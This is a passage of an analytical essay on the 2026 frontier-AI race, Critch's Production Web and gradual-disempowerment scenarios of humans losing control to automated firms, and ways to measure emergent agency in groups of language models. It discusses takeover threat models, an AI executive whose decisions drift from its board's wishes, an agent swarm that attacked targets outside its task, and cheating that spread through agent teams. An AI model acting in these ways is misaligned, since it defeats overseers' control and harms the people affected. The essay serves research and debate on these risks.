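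Armstrong and colleagues found that in a single race, learning that a rival is close gives the leader a reason to cut corners. Knowledge has the opposite effect in a continuing race, because a firm that sees its rival speed up can respond, so the rival has less to gain from speeding up. Secrecy weakens this deterrent. If other firms keep to the pace of safety research, and that pace is half their top speed, a firm that can hide its progress for a year can build a lead worth six months of work at top speed before anyone reacts. Companies in 2026 do react to one another, so the continuing race is the better guide, and it supports letting outside evaluators observe work on unreleased models.

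### Why slowing down alone achieves little

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates what one company could achieve by holding back. The paper starts from a scenario in which three companies each devote half their computing power to making models more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. The 75% figure comes from another group's worked example and is not a forecast, so the comparisons matter more than the percentages.

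| Who slows down | Computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% at all three | 75% |
| One company | 0.06% at that company, 35% at its rivals | 57% |
| All three, under a binding rule | 0.06% at all three | 6% |

One company's restraint thus brings only about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would. Each company gets the full commercial benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the danger it adds. So a voluntary limit would not last in the model, because any company that kept to it would gain by speeding up again. Even without a limit, the race would slow if every company published its findings immediately, because none could get ahead. But real companies publish late and keep some research private.

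### The call for a slowdown and the antitrust suit

Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators with the same access as employees, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination between governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first. The second was harder because competitors that agree to limit their progress may break competition law. Amodei therefore asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies did not need to wait for a waiver to begin.

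Six days later, subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports the subscribers' argument that the leaders' public statements amounted to an illegal agreement, and that slower progress would make the subscriptions less valuable. The subscribers also cite the July employee statement as a sign that the coordination had begun earlier.

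The plaintiffs object to companies replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", but not to a company slowing down by itself. If Gan is right, a company that slows down alone achieves little, and the plaintiffs want to forbid the joint slowdown that would work. As in the cases about pricing software, the law looks for an agreement between competitors. If the courts side with the plaintiffs, rules meant to protect customers will also help keep the race going, although nobody wrote them for that purpose.

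### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document commits each company to internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to review the results. The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalties, though Trump called them "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

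On 3 December the companies and the government set dates, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The companies are to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold the first board committee meetings by then.

The accord sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race. Audits could still make the race less dangerous if they led companies to do more safety work. But if all three companies raised the share of computing power they use for safety from 5% to 25%, they would also race faster, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%.

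In November, Pachocki proposed a limit on development itself. He wants companies to agree not to pass a certain level of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, until they have better ways to understand and monitor AI. He published OpenAI's figures even though they help its competitors. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he did not specify a first limit or a date, and that Microsoft's AI chief doubts whether companies' scores are comparable.

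### Companies that held back

In late November the news site Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies could safely release their strongest models. Some wanted training to stop, and some feared that executives would put profit first, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company.

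Both companies had already delayed some of their work. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that it had paused the training of some systems and delayed a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its own safety standards. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security. Competition therefore does not dictate every decision. However, these delays may not have slowed the industry as a whole, since a company can pause one model while its rivals continue.

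Companies also compete on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says those companies become much more interested in a practice after a few new employees have mentioned it. Amodei is describing his own company's influence, but his account is consistent with Altman's promise to admit outside evaluators, which came soon after Anthropic made the same commitment.

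Amodei acknowledges that this method works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into a race towards both better safety practices and superintelligence. He considers this a bad trade if even the best safety practices are inadequate.

The people who make the main decisions are also easy to name. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* reports that Trump ruled out federal regulation, although some industry leaders had asked for it. Six executives signed the accord, and any of them could have proposed a limit on the speed of development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation shapes what companies find profitable. He also doubts that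 the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for it to slow down.

### Talk that helps to produce a race

Some critics think that describing the race as unstoppable helps to make it so. *Against Racing to AGI* (2025) applies this argument to countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most tasks. A country that expects its rival to race has a reason to start first, and if it does, the rival has a reason to follow. The paper also cites a finding that neither China's public statements nor its known investments showed that it was racing towards AGI. That evidence predates 2026, so it cannot show what China is doing now.

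*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) adds that companies benefit from such talk, because fear of a foreign rival helps them avoid regulation. If so, identifiable companies help promote the race. This explanation does not fit every case, since Amodei has used the threat from authoritarian states to argue against a pause while also asking for new laws.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms race whatever they expect of each other if the danger is low. If it is high enough, restraint can sustain itself. In between, both racing and restraint are stable, and a firm does best to match what it expects its rival to do. In that range, persuading everyone that a race is inevitable could bring one about. But changing what people say may not be enough to end a race. The leaders' joint call for a slowdown, for example, produced no common limit.

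### An agent or a process

The race has strong reinforcing loops, but the evidence for a control loop is weaker. In Gan's model, a company that slows down alone has a reason to speed up again, like Critch's straggler hurrying after his friends. But its rivals also slow down somewhat, so the race stays below its original pace for as long as the company holds back.

The race can continue when the leader changes. By September 2026 Anthropic was, in Karpf's words, beating OpenAI at its own game, and both kept racing. Losing a competitor might matter more. In Gan's model, the share of computing power that goes to capability research falls from 50% to 11% when there are two companies instead of three.

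Nobody has yet tested whether the race adapts, because nobody has imposed a limit on it. Pachocki's proposal to limit perplexity would provide a test. He acknowledges that models can become much more capable by reasoning at length, without improving in perplexity, so companies might respond to the limit by working harder on reasoning. But each company would have its own commercial motive for that, so we could attribute an aim to the race itself only if companies kept up the pace even where this served none of them.

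Treating the race as an agent also predicts less than looking at its members. If the race were an agent that aimed to continue, its leading members would be unlikely to ask for a common limit. Their own interests explain why they ask for one and still keep racing, since each would be safer if all slowed down but would fall behind if it slowed alone. This fits a process sustained by several agents better than a single agent. The race is also less robust than Bitcoin mining, because a handful of companies and two governments could agree to slow it, while anyone with a suitable machine can start mining.

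## A scenario in which companies run without people

A few executives and governments could still agree to end the race among AI companies. In 2021 Critch imagined an economy in which nobody would have that option, because companies no longer needed people. He described this thought experiment, the Production Web, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He used it to explore whether competition could ruin everyone even if each company's software did roughly what its owners wanted.

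### Three versions of one story

In the first version, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Technology companies turn it into software that analyses a firm's cash flows, workflows and internal messages, then recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon let it direct their staff. Firms that automate more outcompete the rest, so the software spreads to nearly every industry.

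The most automated firms, in fields such as materials, construction and utilities, trade with one another until they need nothing from outside. One of them develops software that can replace engineers as well, and within a few years most of these firms have no human workers. People receive many cheap goods, which makes it hard to sue the firms because competition cases depend mainly on whether consumers are worse off. Even board members can't tell whether the firms are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time people agree that the firms' aims conflict with human survival, the factories are well defended and supply people's basic needs. The firms keep producing until they use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines do not.

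Critch then changes who does what:

| Version | Jobs automated first | Money and oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Managers, then engineers | Firms find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose the paper trail |
| 1b | Engineers, then managers | As in 1a |
| 1c | Managers, then engineers | Some banks automate and keep up. Governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms and boom, and stricter countries give in or lose importance |

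All three end the same way. Critch argues that competitive pressure acts as a control loop: a firm that keeps its people loses business until it automates or closes. The loop works whichever jobs are automated first, and whether firms abandon the banks or the banks automate themselves, since people stop managing the money in either case.

The variations illustrate this claim but are not evidence for it, because Critch chose each ending. In a review attached to the post, one reader who admired it doubted that firms always make the most efficient change. Large companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers may object to losing human staff. Where that happens, the loop is weak. But the web needs only industries such as mining, energy and construction, whose customers seldom care who does the work, so it could still form if a few other trades kept their people.

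### Two explanations and two remedies

Critch gives two explanations of the disaster. One is that many agents destroyed humanity together, each playing a significant part and none mainly responsible. The natural remedy is then to give every AI system and company a strong preference against pushing people aside.

The other explanation is that pressure to produce more led to processes that gradually excluded people, who first lost control and then died out. If so, possible remedies are to ease the pressure and to give firms ways to cooperate that they can see are working. Critch does not say how much pressure a given industry could safely bear.

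He thinks the explanations are compatible, like chemical and biological accounts of the human body, and that both remedies are probably necessary. The choice still matters to anyone deciding what to work on. Much of the later debate was about whether the first remedy would be enough.

### Why would a firm work against its owners?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano pressed this question in the comments on Critch's post. A firm whose AI truly served its shareholders would also automate, trade and produce as efficiently as it could, but it would then use the proceeds to benefit them. If food or oxygen ran short, its AI would work as hard to secure them as it did to secure electricity. Christiano could not see at what point in the scenario firms would stop serving their owners.

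Critch replied that an AI can serve its owners more or less well, and that competition makes it serve them less well. Suppose an AI chief executive regularly checks with its board that its decisions match what the board wants. The checks slow the company down, so the board tells it to check less often. The AI may warn that its decisions will drift from the board's wishes, but the board accepts this to keep up with its rivals. Every board would prefer that all the companies keep the checks, but none can arrange this, partly because competition law discourages such agreements.

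In Christiano's view, that AI is simply misaligned, meaning that it does not pursue what its owners want. An AI that keeps its board content from day to day while leading it towards disaster is a standard example of what alignment research tries to prevent. On this view, the scenario is dangerous only to the extent that the individual systems are misaligned, and the first remedy addresses that danger.

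In his second reply, Critch imagined two societies that both want to preserve human values. In one, a faction grows that cares only about efficient business. It makes its society richer, so the other society copies it. The two factions then cooperate with each other more easily than the societies do, because it is simpler to agree on "produce more" than on everything people value. Christiano asked for an example of such cooperation. If American and Chinese manufacturers both wanted to make as many widgets as possible, an American firm that gave Chinese firms its methods would lose money and shrink. Critch answered that two companies could still agree to charge each other less where both gained. They could, but ordinary profit-seeking firms do the same, so this does not show why firms indifferent to people would have an advantage.

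### The cost of looking after people

Much of the disagreement is about a quantity. Christiano thinks that keeping people safe and comfortable would take such a small part of a rich economy that competition could hardly punish it. He imagined an economy whose owners save and reinvest 99% of their income on average, while one owner saves only 95%. By the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, he estimated, that owner's share would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction of income saved, s, the loss is even smaller:

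fraction of original share kept = 10,000^(s ÷ 0.99) ÷ 10,000

| Income saved | Fraction of original share kept |
|---|---|
| 95% | 69% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 75% | 11% |
| 50% | 1% |

The argument therefore holds only if people's needs stay cheap relative to their income. Even the owner who saved half would be about 100 times richer than at the start. But richer rivals could outbid that owner for anything whose supply does not grow with the economy, such as farmland and fresh water, which run out in Critch's story.

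Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the 2013 model of racing teams, added that governments would step in. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced about 40% of the world's output. They regulate companies for much weaker reasons than preventing human extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, leaders would learn of the danger in time, and since there would be few leaders, they could strike a bargain. Critch was less confident. He estimated a chance of 10% or more this century that competing societies would give up control step by step until people died out, compared with about 3% at most for a takeover by a single power.

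Christiano and Critch did not settle how much competition would erode people's control if each AI system served its owner well. Christiano wanted additional researchers to work on making individual systems reliable, while Critch wanted them to find ways for companies and countries to reach agreements. But Critch accepted another commenter's summary that the story depends on both problems, and would stop being plausible if people largely solved either one.

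Christiano also argued that competition rewards firms for producing, whatever their goals. For something in the web to value production for its own sake, either someone must have built an AI that does, or a new agent spread across the firms must have arisen. In his view, Critch had not described such an agent or how it would arise.

### Institutions that no longer need people

A few years later, other researchers extended the worry from companies to whole societies. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence through small improvements in AI, without any system seizing power. People control institutions openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also have a less visible hold on them, because institutions have needed people to function:

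- Economies need workers, so firms have to pay wages, and the wages let people decide what firms make.
- States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so rulers cannot ignore them all. Countries that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens, and their governments often listen to them less.
- Cultures need people to create and pass on ideas. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an otherwise critical essay, finds this part of the argument convincing. Ideas that left people unable to work tended to die out with the groups that held them, and this limit disappears once machines do the work.

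If AI replaces human work and thought in all these roles, people's less visible hold on these systems weakens, even though elections and shops remain. Pressure can also pass from one system to another. Suppose automated firms stop paying most wages, and voters want to tax them to replace the lost income. By then the government may rely on those firms for most of its revenue, and the firms may pay for much of the news voters read. People usually correct a failure in the economy through politics, and a failure in politics through public debate. Kulveit and colleagues fear that all three could fail together, making the loss of human influence effectively irreversible.

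In Critch's Production Web, competition forces firms to ignore people. In gradual disempowerment, even an institution with no rivals could drift away from people's interests, simply because it no longer depended on them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If machines remained poor at some essential kinds of work, the people who did that work would keep their bargaining power.

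### Power for nobody, or for a few

The main objection is that some people would keep power. In an online discussion of the paper, one critic argued that shareholders of automated firms would receive most of the gains and could spend them as they liked. The likely result would be either extreme inequality or a takeover by plainly misaligned AI systems. The critic asked for one concrete story in which each step was plausible and no human ended up with power. Another critic added that people could prevent such an outcome without grand coordination. If they had trustworthy AI advisers, they could ask whether a proposed arrangement would leave them powerless, and shareholders, board members and politicians would, out of self-interest, reject any that did.

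Members of the team gave several answers:

- Developers will mostly build AI to serve companies and governments, not individuals. Chief executives and prime ministers already serve the organisations they lead as much as they direct them, so an AI that is loyal to the organisation may not protect anyone in it.
- Competition takes place on so many levels that an honest adviser may not be able to prevent it. Leaders could see the trap and still walk into it if avoiding it cost too much.
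- The more slowly things change, the harder it is to tell a grab for power from growth that a company needs to survive. One member conceded that the paper should perhaps have covered power grabs.
- Gradual loss of influence could make a sudden takeover more likely, so the two dangers are not alternatives.

The first answer responds well to the idea of personal advisers, but less well to the point about shareholders. A chief executive may feel trapped by a company, but its owners can still sell it, close it or take its profits. It is unclear from the answers how all the owners would lose that ability. The answers better support the claim that most people, who own little, could lose their influence. In that case an existing group would be gaining power, but to those left out it might hardly matter whether a few owners or nobody held it.

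Concentrated power would not prove that disempowerment is permanent either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment must also explain why the usual means of correction would fail. Kulveit and colleagues offer the explanation that failures in one system would spread to others, but how strongly the systems would affect each other is an empirical question.

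### General ability in a network of narrower agents

The automated firms in Critch's story share the work, so no single machine has to be able to do everything. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Distributional AGI Safety* that artificial general intelligence may arrive in this form. Their patchwork hypothesis is that a network of AI agents may be able to do everything people routinely do while no single agent yet can.

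In their example, a client wants a financial report. One agent takes the order and divides the work. Another finds news and company filings, another extracts figures from them, and another writes code to analyse the trends. The first agent then combines the results into a report that none of the agents could have produced alone.

The reasons to expect this are partly economic. A top model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper models that are good enough, and developers make specialised ones to meet the demand. Shared technical standards let agents find one another and pass on work. As agents become easier to connect, the network gets denser. The network could then develop general ability slowly, or suddenly when someone introduces a better program for assigning tasks.

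Single models have become more capable since then, which weakens the argument from missing skills. In 2025 most could handle only software tasks that would take a person less than three hours. By late 2026 the best often completed tasks that would take a person a day or more. Dividing work also adds chances for error. If each of the four agents in the example did its part correctly 95% of the time, and nobody caught the errors, only 81% of the reports would be right. A single agent that was right 85% of the time would do better, though a client might still choose the network if it cost much less. The economic argument is therefore stronger than the argument from missing skills.

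Such a network could include people. Tomašev and colleagues would still call it a patchwork general intelligence, in a weaker sense, if AI agents set the goals and hired people only for narrow or physical tasks. This resembles the late stages of gradual disempowerment, when people still work but have no say in what the work is for.

People might not notice when the network became generally capable, because no single system in it would pass a test of general capability. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems in many fields that none of their members can solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. These signs would show that the network had a new capability, but not whether it had a new goal.

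### Societies of minds, and the institutions that govern them

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) also expect intelligence to grow through networks, but they see this as the normal course of history. Language, writing, law and bureaucracy each let groups do what no member could do alone. Evans and colleagues consider the Sumerian system of grain accounts more intelligent than the scribe who kept them, because the scribe did not understand what the accounts did for the economy.

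They find something similar inside single AI models. Models trained only to give correct answers began to reason as a debate between different voices that questioned and checked one another. Experiments that strengthened this debate indicated that it was partly responsible for the models' success on hard problems. This is good evidence that argument improves reasoning, but weaker evidence about societies, because the voices all belong to one model and have no separate interests to defend.

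Evans and colleagues conclude that correcting AI systems one at a time, as a parent corrects a child, cannot work for billions of agents. They propose institutions with defined roles instead. A court works because everyone knows what a judge, a lawyer and a jury do, whoever fills those roles. Similarly, a labour ministry's AI could check a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's AI could check the government's AI.

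The court's work continues when the participants change, which is the same property that makes the Production Web dangerous. The two differ in the outcome that their rules favour. Critch agrees that processes with this property can be good, and gives competition to develop better regulation as an example.

This proposal faces a difficulty if Kulveit and colleagues are right that courts and ministries have served people partly because people staffed them. The rules of these institutions may not have the same effect once AI systems fill the roles. Evans and colleagues answer that people will remain part of these institutions. That is what they want to happen, but competition could still push people out unless the rules reserved certain decisions for people and someone enforced those rules.

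### What would show the scenario starting or failing

These arguments imply different observations:

| Question | The scenario is starting if | It is failing if |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves large decisions? | Firms drop human approval, and those that keep it lose business | Firms with human approval keep up |
| Who are the customers? | Automated firms sell more and more to one another | Their sales still depend on what people buy |
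| Can owners stop a firm? | Owners ask for a halt or a payout and do not get it | Owners can close, sell or redirect it |
| What do governments do? | Countries loosen their rules to attract automated firms | Strict countries keep their rules and still prosper |
| What can networks do? | Groups of agents regularly solve problems that the best single agent cannot | The best single agent does as well |

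The evidence from 2026 is mostly about parts of firms. Language models set prices in simulated markets, and teams of AI agents wrote code in Vaid's experiments. The cheating that spread through those teams could also occur in a company that replaced its reviewers with an automatic check. But researchers set up both the markets and the teams, and neither the models nor the teams had to find customers or pay bills.

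The AI companies have some of the best tools for automation and strong reasons to use them. AI helped design OpenAI's latest models, but people still made the main decisions. Both OpenAI and Anthropic could also delay training and still compete. People therefore still seem to control these companies, even though the companies use AI heavily.

People mostly kept control of their agents too. Even Moltbook, which Evans and colleagues regard as an early glimpse of a society of agents, depended heavily on instructions that its operators could edit. The swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked targets unrelated to its task is evidence to the contrary, but it fits Christiano's account of a system that fails its owner better than it fits Critch's story, in which the software mostly does what boards ask.

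Governments' behaviour came closest to the scenario. President Trump rejected a slowdown for much the same reason that the countries in version 1c loosen their rules, which is fear of falling behind. However, the voluntary accord he later signed did add outside audits.

Firms that each sought their own profit could produce every observation in the table, so none of these observations would show that the web had become an agent. It would be better evidence if firms gave up profit to keep total production high, for instance by handing orders to a more efficient rival. When one of the two pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues studied had lower costs, the pair did not shift enough sales to it to maximise their joint profit.

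## Measuring and predicting emergent agency

Many firms that each seek profit can look from the outside like a single agent whose goal is production. To test whether a group is such an agent, researchers can look for information that is present in the group as a whole but not in its individual members. They can also change the consequences of the group's actions and see whether it adapts.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

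Information here means a reduction in uncertainty, measured in bits. Learning the result of a fair coin toss gives one bit of information. The mutual information between two things X and Y, written I(X; Y), is the number of bits that knowing one gives about the other.

Information decomposition divides up what several parts tell an observer about an outcome. Suppose Ann and Ben each know something about a meeting. The day is redundant information if both know it, and the building is unique information if only Ann does. If each holds half of a code that reveals the room only when someone combines the halves, the room is synergistic information. For two parts, the total is:

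information from both parts = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose a common standard under which a system's behaviour counts as emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about an outcome that matters for its task.

The standard depends on a choice of definition. An observer can measure how much information A, B and both together provide, but three measurements cannot determine four unknowns. Someone has to choose a definition for one of the unknowns, and different definitions give different results. For example, an alarm might sound only when two independent switches are both on, with each switch on half the time. Together the switches provide 0.81 bits about the alarm, and each alone provides 0.31. One common rule sets the redundant part equal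 to the smaller of the individual amounts, which leaves 0.50 bits of synergy. Another rule gives 0.31 bits, because it counts as synergy only what an observer could learn about the alarm without learning anything about either switch by itself.

### A score for the whole

The number of terms grows so fast that a full decomposition becomes impractical with six or more parts. For larger groups, Riedl and Rosas describe a shortcut called the practical criterion. The researcher chooses a feature of the whole, such as a team's total output, and calculates:

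score = I(whole now; whole later) − the sum of I(part now; whole later) over all parts

A positive score means that the whole predicts its own future better than the parts do when their separate contributions are added up.

In a simple example, two bits change at random at every step, except that whether they match never changes. Their exclusive-or, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match, therefore stays the same. Half of all runs start with a matching pair, so knowing the exclusive-or now provides one bit of information about its future value. Knowing either bit alone provides none, so the score is 1.

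If two bits are always identical and never change during a run, and the whole is their shared value, the whole again predicts itself perfectly, but so does each part. The score is then 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, because the formula subtracts the same information twice.

This double counting can hide real synergy. Suppose each member of a group holds a copy of one lasting bit and also a private bit that changes at random, while the exclusive-or of all the private bits persists. The whole now consists of the lasting bit and the exclusive-or:

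| System | Whole about its own future | Sum of the parts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bits, exclusive-or persists | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 |
| Two identical bits that persist | 1 bit | 2 bits | −1 |
| Both features, two members | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 |
| Both features, ten members | 2 bits | 10 bits | −8 |

The last two systems contain as much synergy as the first. A negative score is therefore not evidence against emergence, especially when a group's members know many of the same things.

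The score also depends on what the researcher chooses as the whole. The exclusive-or of the two identical bits is always 0, so choosing it as the whole would give a score of 0 instead of −1. The first system gets the best score in the table, although nothing in it pursues a goal.

### Ten models and a hidden number

Christoph Riedl tried these measures on groups of language models in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each guessed a number from 0 to 50, and the sum of their guesses had to equal a hidden target. After each round, every agent learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. The agents did not know the size of the group or one another's guesses.

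Agents do worse at this task when they think alike, because their guesses must add up to a target. If the target is 137, ten identical agents will swing forever between all guessing 13, which adds up to 130, and all guessing 14, which adds up to 140. They succeed if three guess 13 and seven guess 14, but nobody can tell them who should guess which number.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a Serbian engineer who likes classical music. The third prompt kept the personas and told agents to consider what the others might guess and to complement them. Riedl treated the group's error as the whole, and measured stability by how well three agents' current guesses together predicted the group's next error.

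| | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical criterion, typical group | Above zero | Above zero | Above zero |
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs of agents | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Stability | About zero | About zero | Clearly above zero |

Success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both in the first ten rounds did better. This makes sense for the task, since agents need to agree on the target and guess differently.

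Synergy thus appeared in groups that coordinated poorly, and the pairwise test detected it least often in the groups that coordinated best. A group that keeps missing its target can still have a pattern in its combined guesses that predicts the next miss, so synergy does not show that the group shares an aim. Even the stability under the third prompt came mostly from agents aligning in pairs, since Riedl could predict the next error little better from three agents than from the best pair.

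The evidence for synergy is fragile. On the practical criterion, only about 3.5% of individual groups gave a significant result, fewer than the 5% normally expected by chance, so the finding depends on pooling many groups. It also depends on the comparison. Riedl repeated the pairwise test with guesses sorted into three levels instead of two. After he removed simple trends over time, the plain and persona groups showed synergy and the third type did not. When he instead compared the groups with simulated agents that followed the feedback independently, only the third type showed synergy. Riedl reasonably prefers the second comparison because it excludes synergy that needs no coordination, but a result that reverses when the comparison changes needs repeating on other tasks.

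The same approach can cover people working with AI. Riedl and Rosas discuss a study in which people improved with an AI's help even on questions the AI could not solve alone, so they cannot just have copied its answers. Riedl and Rosas count this as synergy, even when the AI only prompted people to use knowledge they already had. A crossword solver given a well-timed hint would also meet that standard, so synergy alone does not show that a person and an AI share a goal.

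### Changing what actions lead to

The causal test of Kenton and colleagues comes closer to agency, because it looks for behaviour that depends on its own effects. Their formal version begins with a graph of what influences what. For the mouse on the icy floor, the graph is:

choice → position → cheese

Each item also has a mechanism behind it: the mouse's rule for choosing, the slipperiness of the ice and the usual place of the cheese. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and checks whether the mouse's rule changes.

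Let p be the probability that the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and q the probability that the cheese is on the right. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

| p | q | Chance if it chooses right | Chance if it chooses left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% | Left |
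| 0.5 | 0.9 | 50% | 50% | Either |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 50% | 50% | Either |

In the third row, the floor is so slippery that the mouse usually slides in the opposite direction to the one it chose, so it should choose left to reach cheese on the right. A mouse that learned this would be responding to what its choices achieve. One that simply ran towards the smell would keep choosing right.

The last two rows are a control. When p is 0.5, the mouse's choice has no effect on where it ends up, so moving the cheese should not change the mouse's rule. If the rule changed anyway, the mouse would be reacting to the cheese without trying to reach it.

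The experimenters can also test what the mouse wants by handing out cheese at random, regardless of where it stands. If the mouse then stops adapting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

### Who could run the test on a market

For a seller, the graph would be price → sales → profit. A researcher could change how customers respond to prices and see whether the seller's pricing rule changes. If it does, that would show that the seller is an agent, which few people doubt. To show that two sellers form one agent, the researcher needs a change that makes maximising their joint profit conflict with each seller maximising its own.

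Suppose a customer is worth $200 a year to firm A but would be worth $300 to firm B, which has lower costs. A single agent that controlled both firms would move the customer to B. Firm A, acting for itself, would refuse unless B paid it. The simulations by Calvano and colleagues with unequal costs came close to testing this difference, and the pair of pricing programs did not behave as a single agent would.

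Researchers and competition agencies can repeat such tests in a simulation as often as they like. A company that runs an online marketplace could change its fees for some products and watch how sellers react, though it might have little reason to publish the result. Governments can change a whole market through taxes or rules, but sellers usually know about a new tax in advance, other conditions change at the same time, and no one can rerun the year without the tax. If a market has not adapted after six months, it may just need more time.

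Recommender systems are easier to test because one company controls them. Kenton and colleagues consider a recommender that learns from a model of its users, which the company has built from their past clicks. If people's opinions became easier to change, the model of their clicks would change, and so would the recommendations. The recommender would then be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way, even though its designers used the model to prevent this. A company could test for this by simulating users who are easier or harder to persuade and retraining the recommender on each kind.

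The method can mistake a group for a single agent because it assigns all decisions that serve the same goal to the same agent. It counts a person and a robot that helps the person as one agent, for example, which Kenton and colleagues regard as a flaw to fix. It could likewise count Critch's walkers, who all want dinner, as one agent. The result also depends on which variables the researcher includes in the graph. Someone who left profit out of the seller's graph would conclude that the seller's goal was sales.

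### How well a goal predicts a group

Agency comes in degrees, but the causal test gives only a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a scale in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They model a system as pursuing a goal with some level of skill and otherwise acting at random, and choose the skill level that best fits its behaviour. They then measure how much better this model predicts the behaviour than random guessing does.

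Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to the left or the right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting model gives the mouse's actual moves an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would get the same score, because the measure detects behaviour that is unlikely to be accidental, whether the mouse is seeking the cheese or avoiding it.

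Jørgensen and colleagues used a related idea to measure agency in groups. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in all, each with preferences about pollution. Each country set its own level of pollution by some voting rule, taking account of what the other countries did. The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new levels by treating each country as one agent with preferences of its own. They compared the errors with those of a baseline that ignored the change:

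| How a country decides | Error of the baseline | Error when countries are agents | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises citizens' total benefit, with payments that reward honest reporting | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% |
| Follows the middle vote | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% |
| Lets one citizen, drawn at random, decide | 4.645 | 5.077 | −9.3% |

The same people can therefore closely resemble an agent under one decision rule and not at all under another. When a randomly drawn citizen makes each decision, for example, the country's apparent preferences change with every draw.

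The 95% figure was close to guaranteed, because adding up the citizens' preferences gives the kind of formula the researchers had assumed for a country. The result for the middle vote is more informative, but even there the baseline was easy to beat, and a model that tracked average preferences without treating countries as agents might have done nearly as well. Jørgensen and colleagues call the simulation a proof of concept. They suggest using the method on groups of language models, for example to check whether two AI systems meant to argue against each other are secretly cooperating, but they have not done so.

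They also prove that a group cannot be an agent of this kind if every part that produces its decisions follows a rule that never responds to changes elsewhere in the system, because the group's own rule then cannot respond either. The proof assumes that the description of the group keeps all the information its parts act on. The result fits the verdict on Bitcoin's difficulty rule, which makes the same calculation whatever the consequences. Language models are harder to classify, because a model that nobody retrains can still act differently after reading what happened earlier.

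Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that such scores show only how well a particular model fits a system. They are right that the score depends on the variables and goals the researcher considers. But once those are fixed, the voting simulation could still have come out against treating countries as agents, and under one rule it did. Someone deciding how to regulate a group can benefit from knowing that treating it as an agent predicts how it will react to a change.

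### Warnings before a sudden change

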